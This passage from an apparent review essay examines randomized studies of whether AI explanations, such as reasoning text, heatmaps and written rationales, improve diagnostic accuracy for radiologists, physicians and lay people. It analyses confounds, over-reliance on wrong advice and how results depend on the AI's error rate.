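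Better diagnoses could therefore account for between a third and three fifths of the 7.2 points. That leaves about 3 to 5 points for the reasoning, the length of the text and chance, which would not be statistically significant with a standard error of 3.5 points.

The comparison with the ranked list is even less informative about explanations. The list's first entry was right 15 points less often than the diagnosis in the reasoning text. If radiologists mostly treated the first entry as the AI's answer, the same calculation gives a difference of 7.5 to 13.5 points, and the observed difference was 9.7. They could have done better, because the right diagnosis was second on the list in three more cases, but they often accepted the first entry when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. That would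 be an effect of the format itself, but a fair test would need a list whose first entry matched the diagnosis in the reasoning text.

### Two checks that point in different directions

Spitzer and colleagues recognized that the model's accuracy varied between prompts and checked for its influence in two ways. One was a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct in each case. After this adjustment, the odds that a physician made the correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning output as with the standard output (95% interval 1.1 to 2.5).

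This adjustment works well only if a right diagnosis from the AI helps radiologists about equally in every case. If the model was mostly right on easy cases, which radiologists would have solved anyway, the regression would overestimate how much its right answers helped and subtract too much from the benefit of reasoning. If radiologists depended heavily on help in the few cases where the prompts led to different answers, it would subtract too little. One extra right answer is too little evidence to tell which error is larger.

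The other check kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Reasoning had no significant effect in this subset. According to the study, however, this restriction also removes the cases in which the AI's help affected the radiologists' decisions most.

This reply is partly right. Dropping cases leaves less data, and a case that GPT-4 solved under all three prompts is probably easy, with little room for an explanation to help. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that reasoning does nothing. But the restriction removed cases in which some formats gave the correct diagnosis and others didn't, so a gain in those cases could have come from a better diagnosis rather than from reading the reasoning. The reply is therefore a stronger defense of the claim that the reasoning prompt helps radiologists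 than of the claim that reading the reasoning helps them.

This distinction may not matter to a hospital choosing between the two prompts, because it would get the benefit either way, but it does matter for deciding what to display. If most of the benefit came from the better diagnoses, the hospital could let the model reason and show radiologists only the conclusion, which would save them about 190 words of reading per case.

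### Length, time and people who dropped out

The reasoning text was three times as long as the standard output. A longer text may contain more useful observations, but it may also look more thorough or lead the radiologist to spend longer on the case. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and for the length of the AI's text and the radiologists' answers, the advantage of reasoning over the standard output fell to 2.5 points. This estimate is unreliable because nearly all the reasoning texts were much longer than the standard ones, leaving few of similar length to compare. We therefore can't use these data to separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of using more words.

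Fluent prose can persuade people even when its argument is unsound. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians. Persuasive explanations made lay people more likely to trust an AI's verdict on a skin condition, even when the verdict was wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

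Spitzer and colleagues believe that reasoning improved decisions by helping radiologists judge whether the AI was correct. The comparison with the ranked list supports this most clearly. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed its first entry in at least 63% of cases, compared with 30% for those who saw reasoning. But radiologists who saw the standard output, a much shorter text, followed wrong diagnoses in only 25% to 31% of cases, so reasoning did not help radiologists reject errors any better than the standard output did.

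The difference between reasoning and the standard output appeared when the model was right. Radiologists then gave the model's diagnosis in 91% to 94% of cases with reasoning and 81% to 90% with the standard output. A good explanation should help physicians follow right advice more often without also following wrong advice more often. However, the model was wrong in only four cases with reasoning and five with the standard output, and those were not all the same cases, so one unusually tempting or implausible error could change the results.

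Dropout and exclusions could also have biased the comparison. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not complete the study, 11 failed an attention check and two were duplicate entries. Random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start. If less motivated radiologists gave up more often when they had to read a long text for every case, the remaining members of the reasoning group would be unusually diligent. It is mildly reassuring that the four groups ended up at similar sizes, but different kinds of people may still have left each one.

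The radiologists rated all the forms of help as about equally helpful, even though their accuracy differed depending on which form they received. Their ratings, like those of the intensive care doctors, were a poor guide to the help's effect.

Researchers could easily build a cleaner version of the experiment. They could have GPT-4 reason about each case once, then show one group only its final diagnosis and another group the same diagnosis with the reasoning. The model's accuracy would be the same in both groups. A third group could see the diagnosis with a text that was as long as the reasoning but only restated the case. This text would serve the same purpose as the random heatmap in the hotel-review experiment.

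### Heatmaps with identical predictions

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest earlier evidence that explanations improve experts' decisions. Its two preregistered experiments randomly assigned participants to see either an AI's score alone or the same score with a heatmap. Because the scores were identical in both groups, the problem in the GPT-4 experiment does not arise.

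In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 images of products for faults such as missing components. The AI rated each product from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Everyone also saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions with help from a similar score.

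| Result | Factory: score alone | Factory: score and heatmap | X-rays: score alone | X-rays: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The explanation effect was 7.7 points in the factory (P = 0.001) and 4.7 points among the radiologists (P = 0.01). The heatmap did not significantly change how long people took over each image in either experiment.

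The two gains came about in different ways. Factory workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. Nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%. Workers who saw only the AI's score averaged well below the AI, which suggests that they often rejected good advice because they had no way to check it.

Radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. They found no more lesions than the other group, so their higher balanced accuracy must have come entirely from clearing healthy patients. With sensitivity unchanged, their specificity must have risen by twice the gain in the average of the two:

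score alone: (2 × 79.1) − 90.4 = 67.8%

score and heatmap: (2 × 83.8) − 90.4 = 77.2%

By the same calculation, the AI had a specificity of 93.0% but found only 71.4% of the lesions. Radiologists raise many false alarms because missing a lesion is more serious, whereas this AI raised few. Following the AI more closely would therefore have reduced their false alarms even if the heatmaps did not help them judge any particular prediction.

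The table allows a rough check of how much this result depended on the AI's accuracy. With heatmaps, agreement rose by 9.7 points on images that the AI got right and by 6.9 points on those it got wrong. Since the answer was either "lesion" or "no lesion", the share of correct answers would rise as long as:

9.7 × (share the AI got right) > 6.9 × (share the AI got wrong)

A heatmap with these effects would raise accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 42% of the time, which is true of almost any AI that a hospital would consider using. But it would also lead radiologists to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

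Fok and Weld's idea of verification fits the difference between the experiments' results. A factory worker can compare the highlighted part of a circuit board with a picture of a faultless one and see whether a component is missing, whereas a radiologist looking at a highlighted part of a lung may not be able to tell whether a faint shadow there is a lesion. This interpretation was made after the results were known, and the tasks differed in many other ways, including the AI's accuracy and the participants' training.

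Giving both groups identical scores does not show why the heatmap helped. The score gave only the likelihood that something was wrong, while the heatmap also showed where to look, so a worker could benefit from it without learning anything about the AI's reasons. That benefit counts as an explanation effect under the definition used here, but a plain arrow pointing to the suspected fault might have worked just as well. The radiologists with the score alone spent only about 11 seconds on each X-ray, and finding the right spot for them may help more when they work that fast. A group that saw an arrow would separate the value of the location from the value of the rest of the heatmap, and a group that saw a randomly placed heatmap would show whether colour alone makes people follow the AI.

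AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a 2023 study in which physicians diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the advice came with an annotation marking the area it was based on.

### Trials of complete assistants

Many trials of language models compare physicians who have an AI assistant with physicians who do not. The assistant may suggest diagnoses, explain them, recommend tests and answer questions. These trials can show that an assistant is useful, but they measure the combined effect of everything it offers.

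In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who could use an ordinary language-model chatbot did not diagnose significantly better than physicians with only conventional resources. The model alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. Access to an assistant that could explain its answers was evidently not enough to improve diagnosis significantly. But physicians had to write their own prompts, so we can't tell whether they saw good explanations and ignored them or never obtained any. The trial could have distinguished these possibilities by automatically giving one group the model's diagnosis for every case and another group both the diagnosis and the model's reasons.

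Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) followed up on that result in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using a version of GPT-4 prompted to work with a clinician. The clinician and the system each analyse a case. The system then sets out where they agree and disagree, comments on every suggested diagnosis and invites questions. Seventy clinicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. One group of 27 saw the system's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered alone first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

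Clinicians randomly assigned to have the AI go first scored 85%. Those assigned to have it go second scored 75% on their first answers, using conventional resources, and 82% after revising them with the AI. The rise from 75% to 82% includes whatever clinicians gained from reconsidering a case. The difference between 85% and 75% is free of order effects because it compares first answers from different groups, but clinicians who knew they could revise their answers may have put less work into the first ones.

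The scoring makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the explanation. Everett and colleagues used a 19-point scale that gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so the reasons the system gave were also part of the answer clinicians had to write. The benefit extended beyond the points for reasoning, though, as scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose by 14.9% among clinicians who saw the AI second. Fourteen of the 43 clinicians in that group asked the system no questions, and all 14 still changed some of their answers after reading its analysis.

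Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for their success where the 2024 trial had failed. The two trials used the same vignettes and scoring scheme, and unaided clinicians scored about the same in both trials, as did the unaided model. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, and a facilitator showed the later participants how to paste each case into the system. To show that the design made the difference, a trial would need to randomly assign clinicians to the ordinary chatbot or the collaborative one and give both groups the same demonstration.

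An interactive assistant also makes it difficult to keep the prediction the same for every physician. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's suggestions included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them first, and in 3% when it was not. The system was supposed to analyse the case independently but was partly repeating what clinicians had entered. It could also give different diagnoses to different people who pasted in the same vignette. To measure the effect of its explanations, researchers would have to save one response for each case, show everyone the same diagnoses, and remove the evidence and critique for one group.

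The largest gain came in a trial on diagnosing rare diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to use either internet search alone or internet search plus their model, RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was 28.0% with search alone and 49.4% with both, a difference of 21.4 percentage points (95% interval 11.2 to 31.7).

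The physicians in both groups had also given diagnoses without any help. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 28.0% in the control group once its members could use the internet, and from 13.3% to 49.4% in the RaDaR group. Comparing aided with unaided answers is therefore not enough to isolate the effect of RaDaR. A study of the RaDaR group alone would have found a gain of 36 points, of which internet search and a second attempt could have supplied about 16.

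None of this shows whether RaDaR's reasoning helped, because the trial has no group with internet access and RaDaR's list of diseases but not its reasoning. The list alone might produce much of the gain. A physician may miss a rare disease because its name never occurs to her, and once an assistant suggests the name, she can look up the disease and compare it with the patient's symptoms.

That group would also help explain why physicians with RaDaR were more confident in their wrong diagnoses. They reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of them, compared with 27.1% in the control group. A convincing argument for the wrong disease could cause this, but so could knowing that a specialized system had suggested it. Hospitals would need to know which, because if the argument is the cause, they could remove it and keep the suggestion.

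Endocrinologists have tested a similar assistant but have not measured the effect of its explanations separately. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior specialists reconsider their diagnoses of difficult cases after reading the output of PULSE, which combines a language model with searches of the scientific literature. When their first diagnosis was wrong and PULSE disagreed with it, individual specialists corrected it between 35% and 47% of the time. PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of the cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone, so they could have improved a lot just by copying it. To show that the reasoning or the literature helped, Huang and colleagues would need junior specialists who reconsidered the same cases with only PULSE's diagnoses, and others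 who reconsidered them with no help.

### The comparison groups that attribution requires

A trial could separate these influences by giving each group one more component than the last:

| Group | What physicians receive | What the difference from the previous group measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The cases and their usual resources | – |
| Prediction | The AI's diagnosis as well | Assistance effect |
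| Filler | The same diagnosis and a text as long as the explanation that only restates the case | Effect of a longer text and more time on the case |
| Explanation | The same diagnosis and the AI's reasons, in place of the filler | Effect of the reasons themselves |
| Complete assistant | The same diagnosis and reasons, and the chance to ask questions | Effect of conversation |

Comparison with the filler group separates the effect of what the explanation says from the effect that any text of that length would have. For images, a randomly placed heatmap would serve as the filler.

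Senoner and colleagues included the prediction and explanation groups and gave both identical predictions. Spitzer and colleagues included approximate versions of both groups and a group without AI, but the diagnoses differed across groups. The trials by Goh and colleagues, Everett and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues compared the first and last groups in the table, and none included the middle three.

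Few teams could recruit enough physicians for all five groups. A team that wants to know only whether to display the explanation can leave out the group without AI, because estimating the explanation's effect does not require it. If Spitzer and colleagues had divided their 101 radiologists between just the prediction and explanation groups, with the same diagnoses in each, the standard error of the difference would have been about 2.4 points instead of about 3.5.

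## Experiments that control whether the AI is right or wrong

Each radiologist in the GPT-4 experiment saw at most a handful of wrong diagnoses, too few to show reliably how an explanation affects people when the AI is mistaken. Researchers can get around this by planting wrong advice or by choosing cases that the AI has already misjudged. They then score people separately on right and wrong advice. The two scores combine as follows:

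overall accuracy = (AI's accuracy × user's accuracy when the AI is right) + (AI's error rate × user's accuracy when the AI is wrong)

An explanation that makes people follow the AI more readily tends to raise their accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. Average accuracy shows only the net effect, which depends on how often the AI was right in that study.

The meal experiment shows how much this can matter. Workers did slightly better with ingredient lists than with similar meals when the AI was right, but much worse when it was wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the overall scores were:

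similar meals: (0.75 × 0.78) + (0.25 × 0.63) = 0.743

ingredient lists: (0.75 × 0.81) + (0.25 × 0.48) = 0.728

If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the workers had behaved in the same way, ingredient lists would have come out ahead, with 77.7% against 76.5%. The two explanations would tie at:

15 / (15 + 3) = 83%

The 15 is the number of points that lists lose when the AI is wrong, and the 3 is the number they gain when it is right. This calculation applies the formula to percentages published by Buçinca and colleagues, who did not do the calculation themselves. Because the 3-point gain is small, a small error in it would move the tie point a lot. If the true gain were 1 point, lists would need an AI that was right 94% of the time to tie, and if it were 5 points, 75% would be enough.

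### Clinicians who received wrong advice

In a 2023 trial, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians patient vignettes and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. Each clinician judged two vignettes without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One bias made the model rate pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

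Clinicians scored 73.0% without AI. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Source of the advice | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing or may have restored more than half of the lost accuracy. They might have exposed the bias by colouring parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but a clinician who noticed this would still have had to work out that the model was responding to the patient's age.

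The biased predictions harmed performance far more than the standard ones helped it. The heatmaps made little difference in either case, so this trial is evidence more about the danger of bad predictions than about the danger of explanations.

In an experiment on choosing antidepressants, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found signs that explanations can do harm. They showed 220 clinicians vignettes of patients with depression, some with a recommendation from an AI, and scored each choice by whether it agreed with a panel of experts. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that was brief and easy to understand, clinicians chose significantly worse than they did without AI.

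That comparison includes the harm done by the wrong recommendation itself. Wrong recommendations in other formats did not significantly lower accuracy, so the easy explanation may have added to the harm. But the result could be significant in one format and not in another just by chance.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions compared two kinds of AI explanation, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, in an experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with help from a simulated AI that was right on about six of them. One group saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the AI's diagnosis. The other group got a prototype explanation, which was a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had named.

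When the AI's advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly if they saw boxes and 85.3% if they saw prototypes. When the advice was wrong, they diagnosed 23.6% correctly with boxes and 26.1% with prototypes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right, but they did not rate its advice as significantly more useful.

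At these rates, boxes would beat prototypes whenever the AI was right more than 25% of the time. The low scores with wrong advice are more worrying than the difference between the formats. They may be partly due to the software, which filled in the AI's diagnosis for physicians to accept, edit or discard, so accepting it took the least work. The experiment had no group that saw only the prediction, so the difference between formats could mean that boxes helped or that prototypes distracted physicians from advice they would otherwise have followed.

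### Lay people, physicians and four forms of help

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, report the two experiments behind the Columbia article on misinformed patients. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Participants saw one of four forms of help, assigned at random:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence, with no further explanation
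- the same with a heatmap
- the same with similar images that had the diagnosis the AI had predicted
- the same with an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images

In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 moles were melanomas or harmless. Half of the images showed melanomas, and the AI was right on 10 of the 12. Average accuracy was 69.7% without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with each form of help.

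| Form of help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap as well | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images as well | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation as well | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats fall in the same order in every column. The more a format helped people when the AI was right, the more it hurt them when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if explanations made people defer to the AI without helping them judge it. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. It came out 2.9 points ahead overall only because right advice was five times as common as wrong advice. The four formats did not differ significantly in final accuracy, but the written explanation's greater harm with wrong advice was statistically significant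 (P = 0.035).

A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and the researchers gave them to GPT-4V to explain. GPT-4V therefore argued for wrong diagnoses as readily as for right ones. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was irregular enough to make the claim plausible.

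Lay people seem to have accepted the AI's diagnosis whether or not the text argued for it well. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and how well it supported a diagnosis. Among the explanations they rated poorly, written ones still raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than heatmaps did when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have given the text a confident tone, so more cautious wording might have persuaded fewer people.

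Most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Half of the images were melanomas, so the overall gain of 6.1 points implies a rise of only about 1 point on those. AI help mainly reduced false alarms, as heatmaps did for the radiologists who checked X-rays for lung lesions.

The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, without knowing the patient's history. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and AI help raised that by 21.5 points, to about 33%. Their list included the right diagnosis in 16.1% of cases without AI and about 60% with it.

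Physicians improved most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, and least with the written explanation, by 17.7 points. The 95% interval for this 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better. Clinicians may do best without explanations, but the experiment doesn't establish this because the interval includes zero. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever its format.

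Written explanations did help physicians in another way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Across physicians, the correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. A physician who recognizes when she may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which is often the right decision in primary care, so this benefit could matter even if her first diagnosis is no better.

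### Does expertise protect people from wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues conclude that medical training protected the physicians. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's article about the study, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's explanation against their training, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

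That account is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy is weak evidence for it. Without AI, they were wrong nearly nine times out of ten. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with a wrong one from the AI has followed bad advice, but her accuracy doesn't fall. Lay people were right about 70% of the time, so bad advice could lower their accuracy far more.

The physicians also often failed to follow good advice. The AI was right on about 79% of the cases they saw, more than twice their own final score. If wrong advice had almost no effect on them, the overall gain of 21.5 points implies a gain of about 27 points when the AI was right. They would still have been correct in fewer than 40% of those cases. Physicians who are reluctant to change their first answer will appear resilient to wrong advice, but they will also under-rely on the AI when it is right.

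To allow for the difference in tasks, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed a participant as deferential if she was right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (P = 0.037). Columbia DBMI presents this as evidence that resistance to bad advice grows with clinical experience.

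However, someone can count as deferential by this definition without ever following the AI. Each physician saw two or three cases that the AI got wrong. If she ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each one, the probability that she would miss them all is:

0.885^2.5 = 0.74

About three quarters of physicians would therefore count as deferential even if they had never looked at the AI's advice. Students know less dermatology, so more of them would miss every one of these cases for that reason alone. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI, because people who know less are more likely to meet the definition.

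In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023) that AuntMinnieEurope reported, physicians read X-rays with advice that was always correct, with or without an annotation on the image. The annotation helped non-radiologists considerably more than radiologists, which fits the large gains of lay people in the mole experiment when the AI was right. But because the experiment included no wrong advice, it cannot show what the non-radiologists would have lost by trusting the annotations. The mole experiment suggests that the loss could be larger than the gain.

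In the Johns Hopkins experiment, when the AI's advice was right, boxes worked better than prototypes for non-radiologists only if the AI displayed high confidence, and for radiologists only if it displayed low confidence. Radiologists may have been ready to accept high-confidence advice in either format, and may have needed to see the spot only when the displayed confidence was low. The result was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.04), so the experiment needs repeating.

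A better test of expertise would use cases that the physicians diagnose correctly about 70% of the time without help. It would also count how often each physician switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one, and how often from one wrong diagnosis to another.

### Showing the advice before or after the user's own answer

Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to see the advice before or after giving their own answer. Those who saw it first answered with the AI's help, then reconsidered with the advice hidden. So everyone answered twice and had seen the same information by the end.

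The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Lay people who saw the advice first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw it second, and physicians who saw it first were 2.0 points less accurate (95% interval −9.1 to +5.0). Final scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues were also close, whether the AI or the clinician went first.

The evidence that early advice increases deference is weaker than some accounts of the study suggest. Among lay people, the share classed as deferential was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first, but the increase was not significant for any of the four formats. The largest increase among physicians, 19 points, came with written explanations. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so that increase amounts to three or four people. The team claims only that showing the diagnosis first "may lead to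 stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stay too close to the first answer they see, in the published abstract listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*.

Asking users to answer first is still defensible. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's formula corrected its errors better if they had priced the apartment themselves beforehand. But answering first takes extra time on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. Ghassemi and Xu's team suggest a version that might save some of that time, in which the clinician offers a diagnosis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider.

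### Planted errors and real ones

People in these experiments often see more AI errors than they would at work. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 participants, mostly physicians, saw chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation and with none, and half of the AI's diagnoses were wrong. Participants trusted half of the wrong diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. But each participant saw only one right and one wrong diagnosis per format, so a format's score may depend more on how difficult those two X-rays were than on the format.

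Frequent errors can change how people behave. Someone who catches the AI in several mistakes will probably start to check everything and reject more of its advice, both right and wrong. A clinician whose AI errs once in 50 cases may stop checking. If so, experiments with many errors understate over-reliance in ordinary use. Explanations could also have a different effect in ordinary use, because people who have stopped checking may not read them.

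In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied 94 radiographers and students. Their AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. Participants saw a heatmap for each image and then the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students judged examinations showing a fracture or other abnormality. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, although each person judged only three examinations and nobody told them the right answers.

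Planted errors may also be easier to spot, like the avocados and bacon that the AI in the meal experiment listed for apples and beets. Real systems probably make many of their errors on ambiguous cases, in which the doctor is unsure too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dermatologist overrules 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the experiment would overstate her overall accuracy by 3 points:

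0.10 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.03

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, expert radiologists drew the boxes, including those for wrong diagnoses, and could choose a convincing spot each time. A real system might highlight something outside the lung. Some errors in that experiment were also much easier for physicians to catch than others. Among physicians who saw prototypes, 14 of 24 gave the right diagnosis when the AI mistook pneumonia for congestion in the lungs, but only two of 31 did when it missed a broken rib and reported a nodule. The average could have been very different with another set of eight cases.

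Experimenters can select an AI's real errors instead of inventing them. Xu and colleagues left their models' outputs unchanged and selected images to fix the share that the models got right. However, selection can misrepresent a model's accuracy. The physicians' AI was right on about 79% of the cases they saw, but its balanced accuracy across the four main conditions in the experiment was only 48% in testing. The selected cases made a mediocre model look good, and they may have been easier than the cases a physician would want help with.

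Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also selected real errors, and they found that an explanation can reduce one kind of mistake without increasing another. In a small experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation added. Only the explanation raised their confidence, and it did so without making them more accurate, as in several of the medical reader studies.

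The result was very different for logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Eighty people were divided between four forms of help, and the AI was right on six of the ten questions. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw a written explanation scored 72.5%, higher than the AI's 60%. The group with explanations followed right answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%) and also corrected wrong ones more often (47.5% against 27.5%). With 20 people in each group, the effect sizes are uncertain, but the pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since readers can check an explanation of a logic question against the question's text. They can seldom check an explanation about a mole in this way.

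### Reporting results for a range of error rates

A study that reports its results separately for right and wrong advice lets readers estimate the effect for an AI with a different error rate:

effect of the explanation = (AI's accuracy × effect when the AI is right) + (AI's error rate × effect when the AI is wrong)

The table applies this to five comparisons. Effects are in percentage points. The last column gives the AI accuracy above which the first-named format does better overall.

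| Comparison | Effect when the AI is right | Effect when the AI is wrong | AI accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists against similar meals | +3.0 | −15.0 | 83% |
| Written explanation against prediction alone, lay people judging moles | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% |
| Heatmap against score alone, radiologists looking for lung lesions | +9.7 | −6.9 | 42% |
| Boxes against prototypes, physicians reading chest X-rays | +7.5 | −2.5 | 25% |
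| Written explanation against answer alone, logic questions | +26.7 | +20.0 | Any |

Few hospitals would consider an AI that was right less than 58% of the time, so in practice the first-named format leads to more correct answers in all three medical comparisons. But counting correct answers treats every mistake alike. In the mole experiment, the written explanation gained about 4.0 correct answers per 100 moles from right advice and lost about 1.1 to wrong advice. The benefit would disappear if each lost answer mattered nearly four times as much as each gained one, which is quite possible if the lost answers are melanomas that a person would have recognised without the AI.

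Researchers can allow for this by splitting the results again, into diseased and healthy cases. A reader could then weight missed cancers more heavily and adjust for how common the disease is in her own clinic. Half of the moles in the experiment were melanomas, a far higher share than among the moles that people photograph at home. Splitting the results makes the estimates less precise, because each participant sees very few cases of each kind. Xu and colleagues showed each participant only two wrong verdicts, which would average one missed melanoma and one false alarm if the errors were evenly divided.

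These estimates all assume that changing the AI's accuracy would not change how people respond to right advice or to wrong advice. They are most reliable near the accuracy that participants experienced, so we should have little confidence in the estimates for an AI that is right 99% of the time. Researchers can test the assumption by randomly giving some participants a more accurate AI than others. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Groh and colleagues that did this with primary care physicians and skin conditions. The gap in the physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed with an AI that was right 84% of the time and widened with one that was right 47% of the time. A similar experiment with and without explanations would show whether the effect of explanations changes with the AI's accuracy as the formula predicts.

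## Studies closer to working practice, and what diagnostic accuracy leaves out

Most medical studies of explanations treat diagnostic accuracy on selected cases as the end-task, but accuracy is a proxy for better care. Physicians who diagnose more test cases correctly do not necessarily make their patients healthier.

An explanation reaches the patient in several steps. It has to change the physician's diagnosis, the new diagnosis has to change what she does, and the new treatment has to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation corrects the diagnosis of 4 patients in every 100. If half of those corrections change the treatment, and a quarter of the changed treatments make a difference to the patient, the number who benefit is:

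4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 per 100, or one patient in 200

A more accurate diagnosis may not lead to better treatment or better health. A dermatologist who mistakes a melanoma for an unusual nevus may remove it for examination anyway, so correcting her diagnosis would not change the treatment. A patient may miss the operation, or may have a tumour that grows too slowly ever to harm him. An explanation can also affect patients without changing a diagnosis, because a physician who spends time reading it has less time for other patients. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026), an article on eye care, points out that an AI model with good test results can still fail in a clinic if it produces so many false alarms that specialists cannot see all the patients referred to them.

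*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a decision one step beyond diagnosis, whether to refer a patient for suspected glaucoma (a disease that damages the optic nerve). The 87 optometrists made the right decision 51% of the time alone and 60% of the time with AI. Explanations did not raise accuracy, although they led the optometrists to agree with the AI more. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, following it more often in randomly chosen cases should have raised accuracy. The extra agreement was therefore probably concentrated on the AI's mistakes, and one of the two types of explanation tested did increase over-reliance.

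Studies in working clinics can also follow treatment and recovery. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some of the clinicians had an AI assistant that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant, but patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups.

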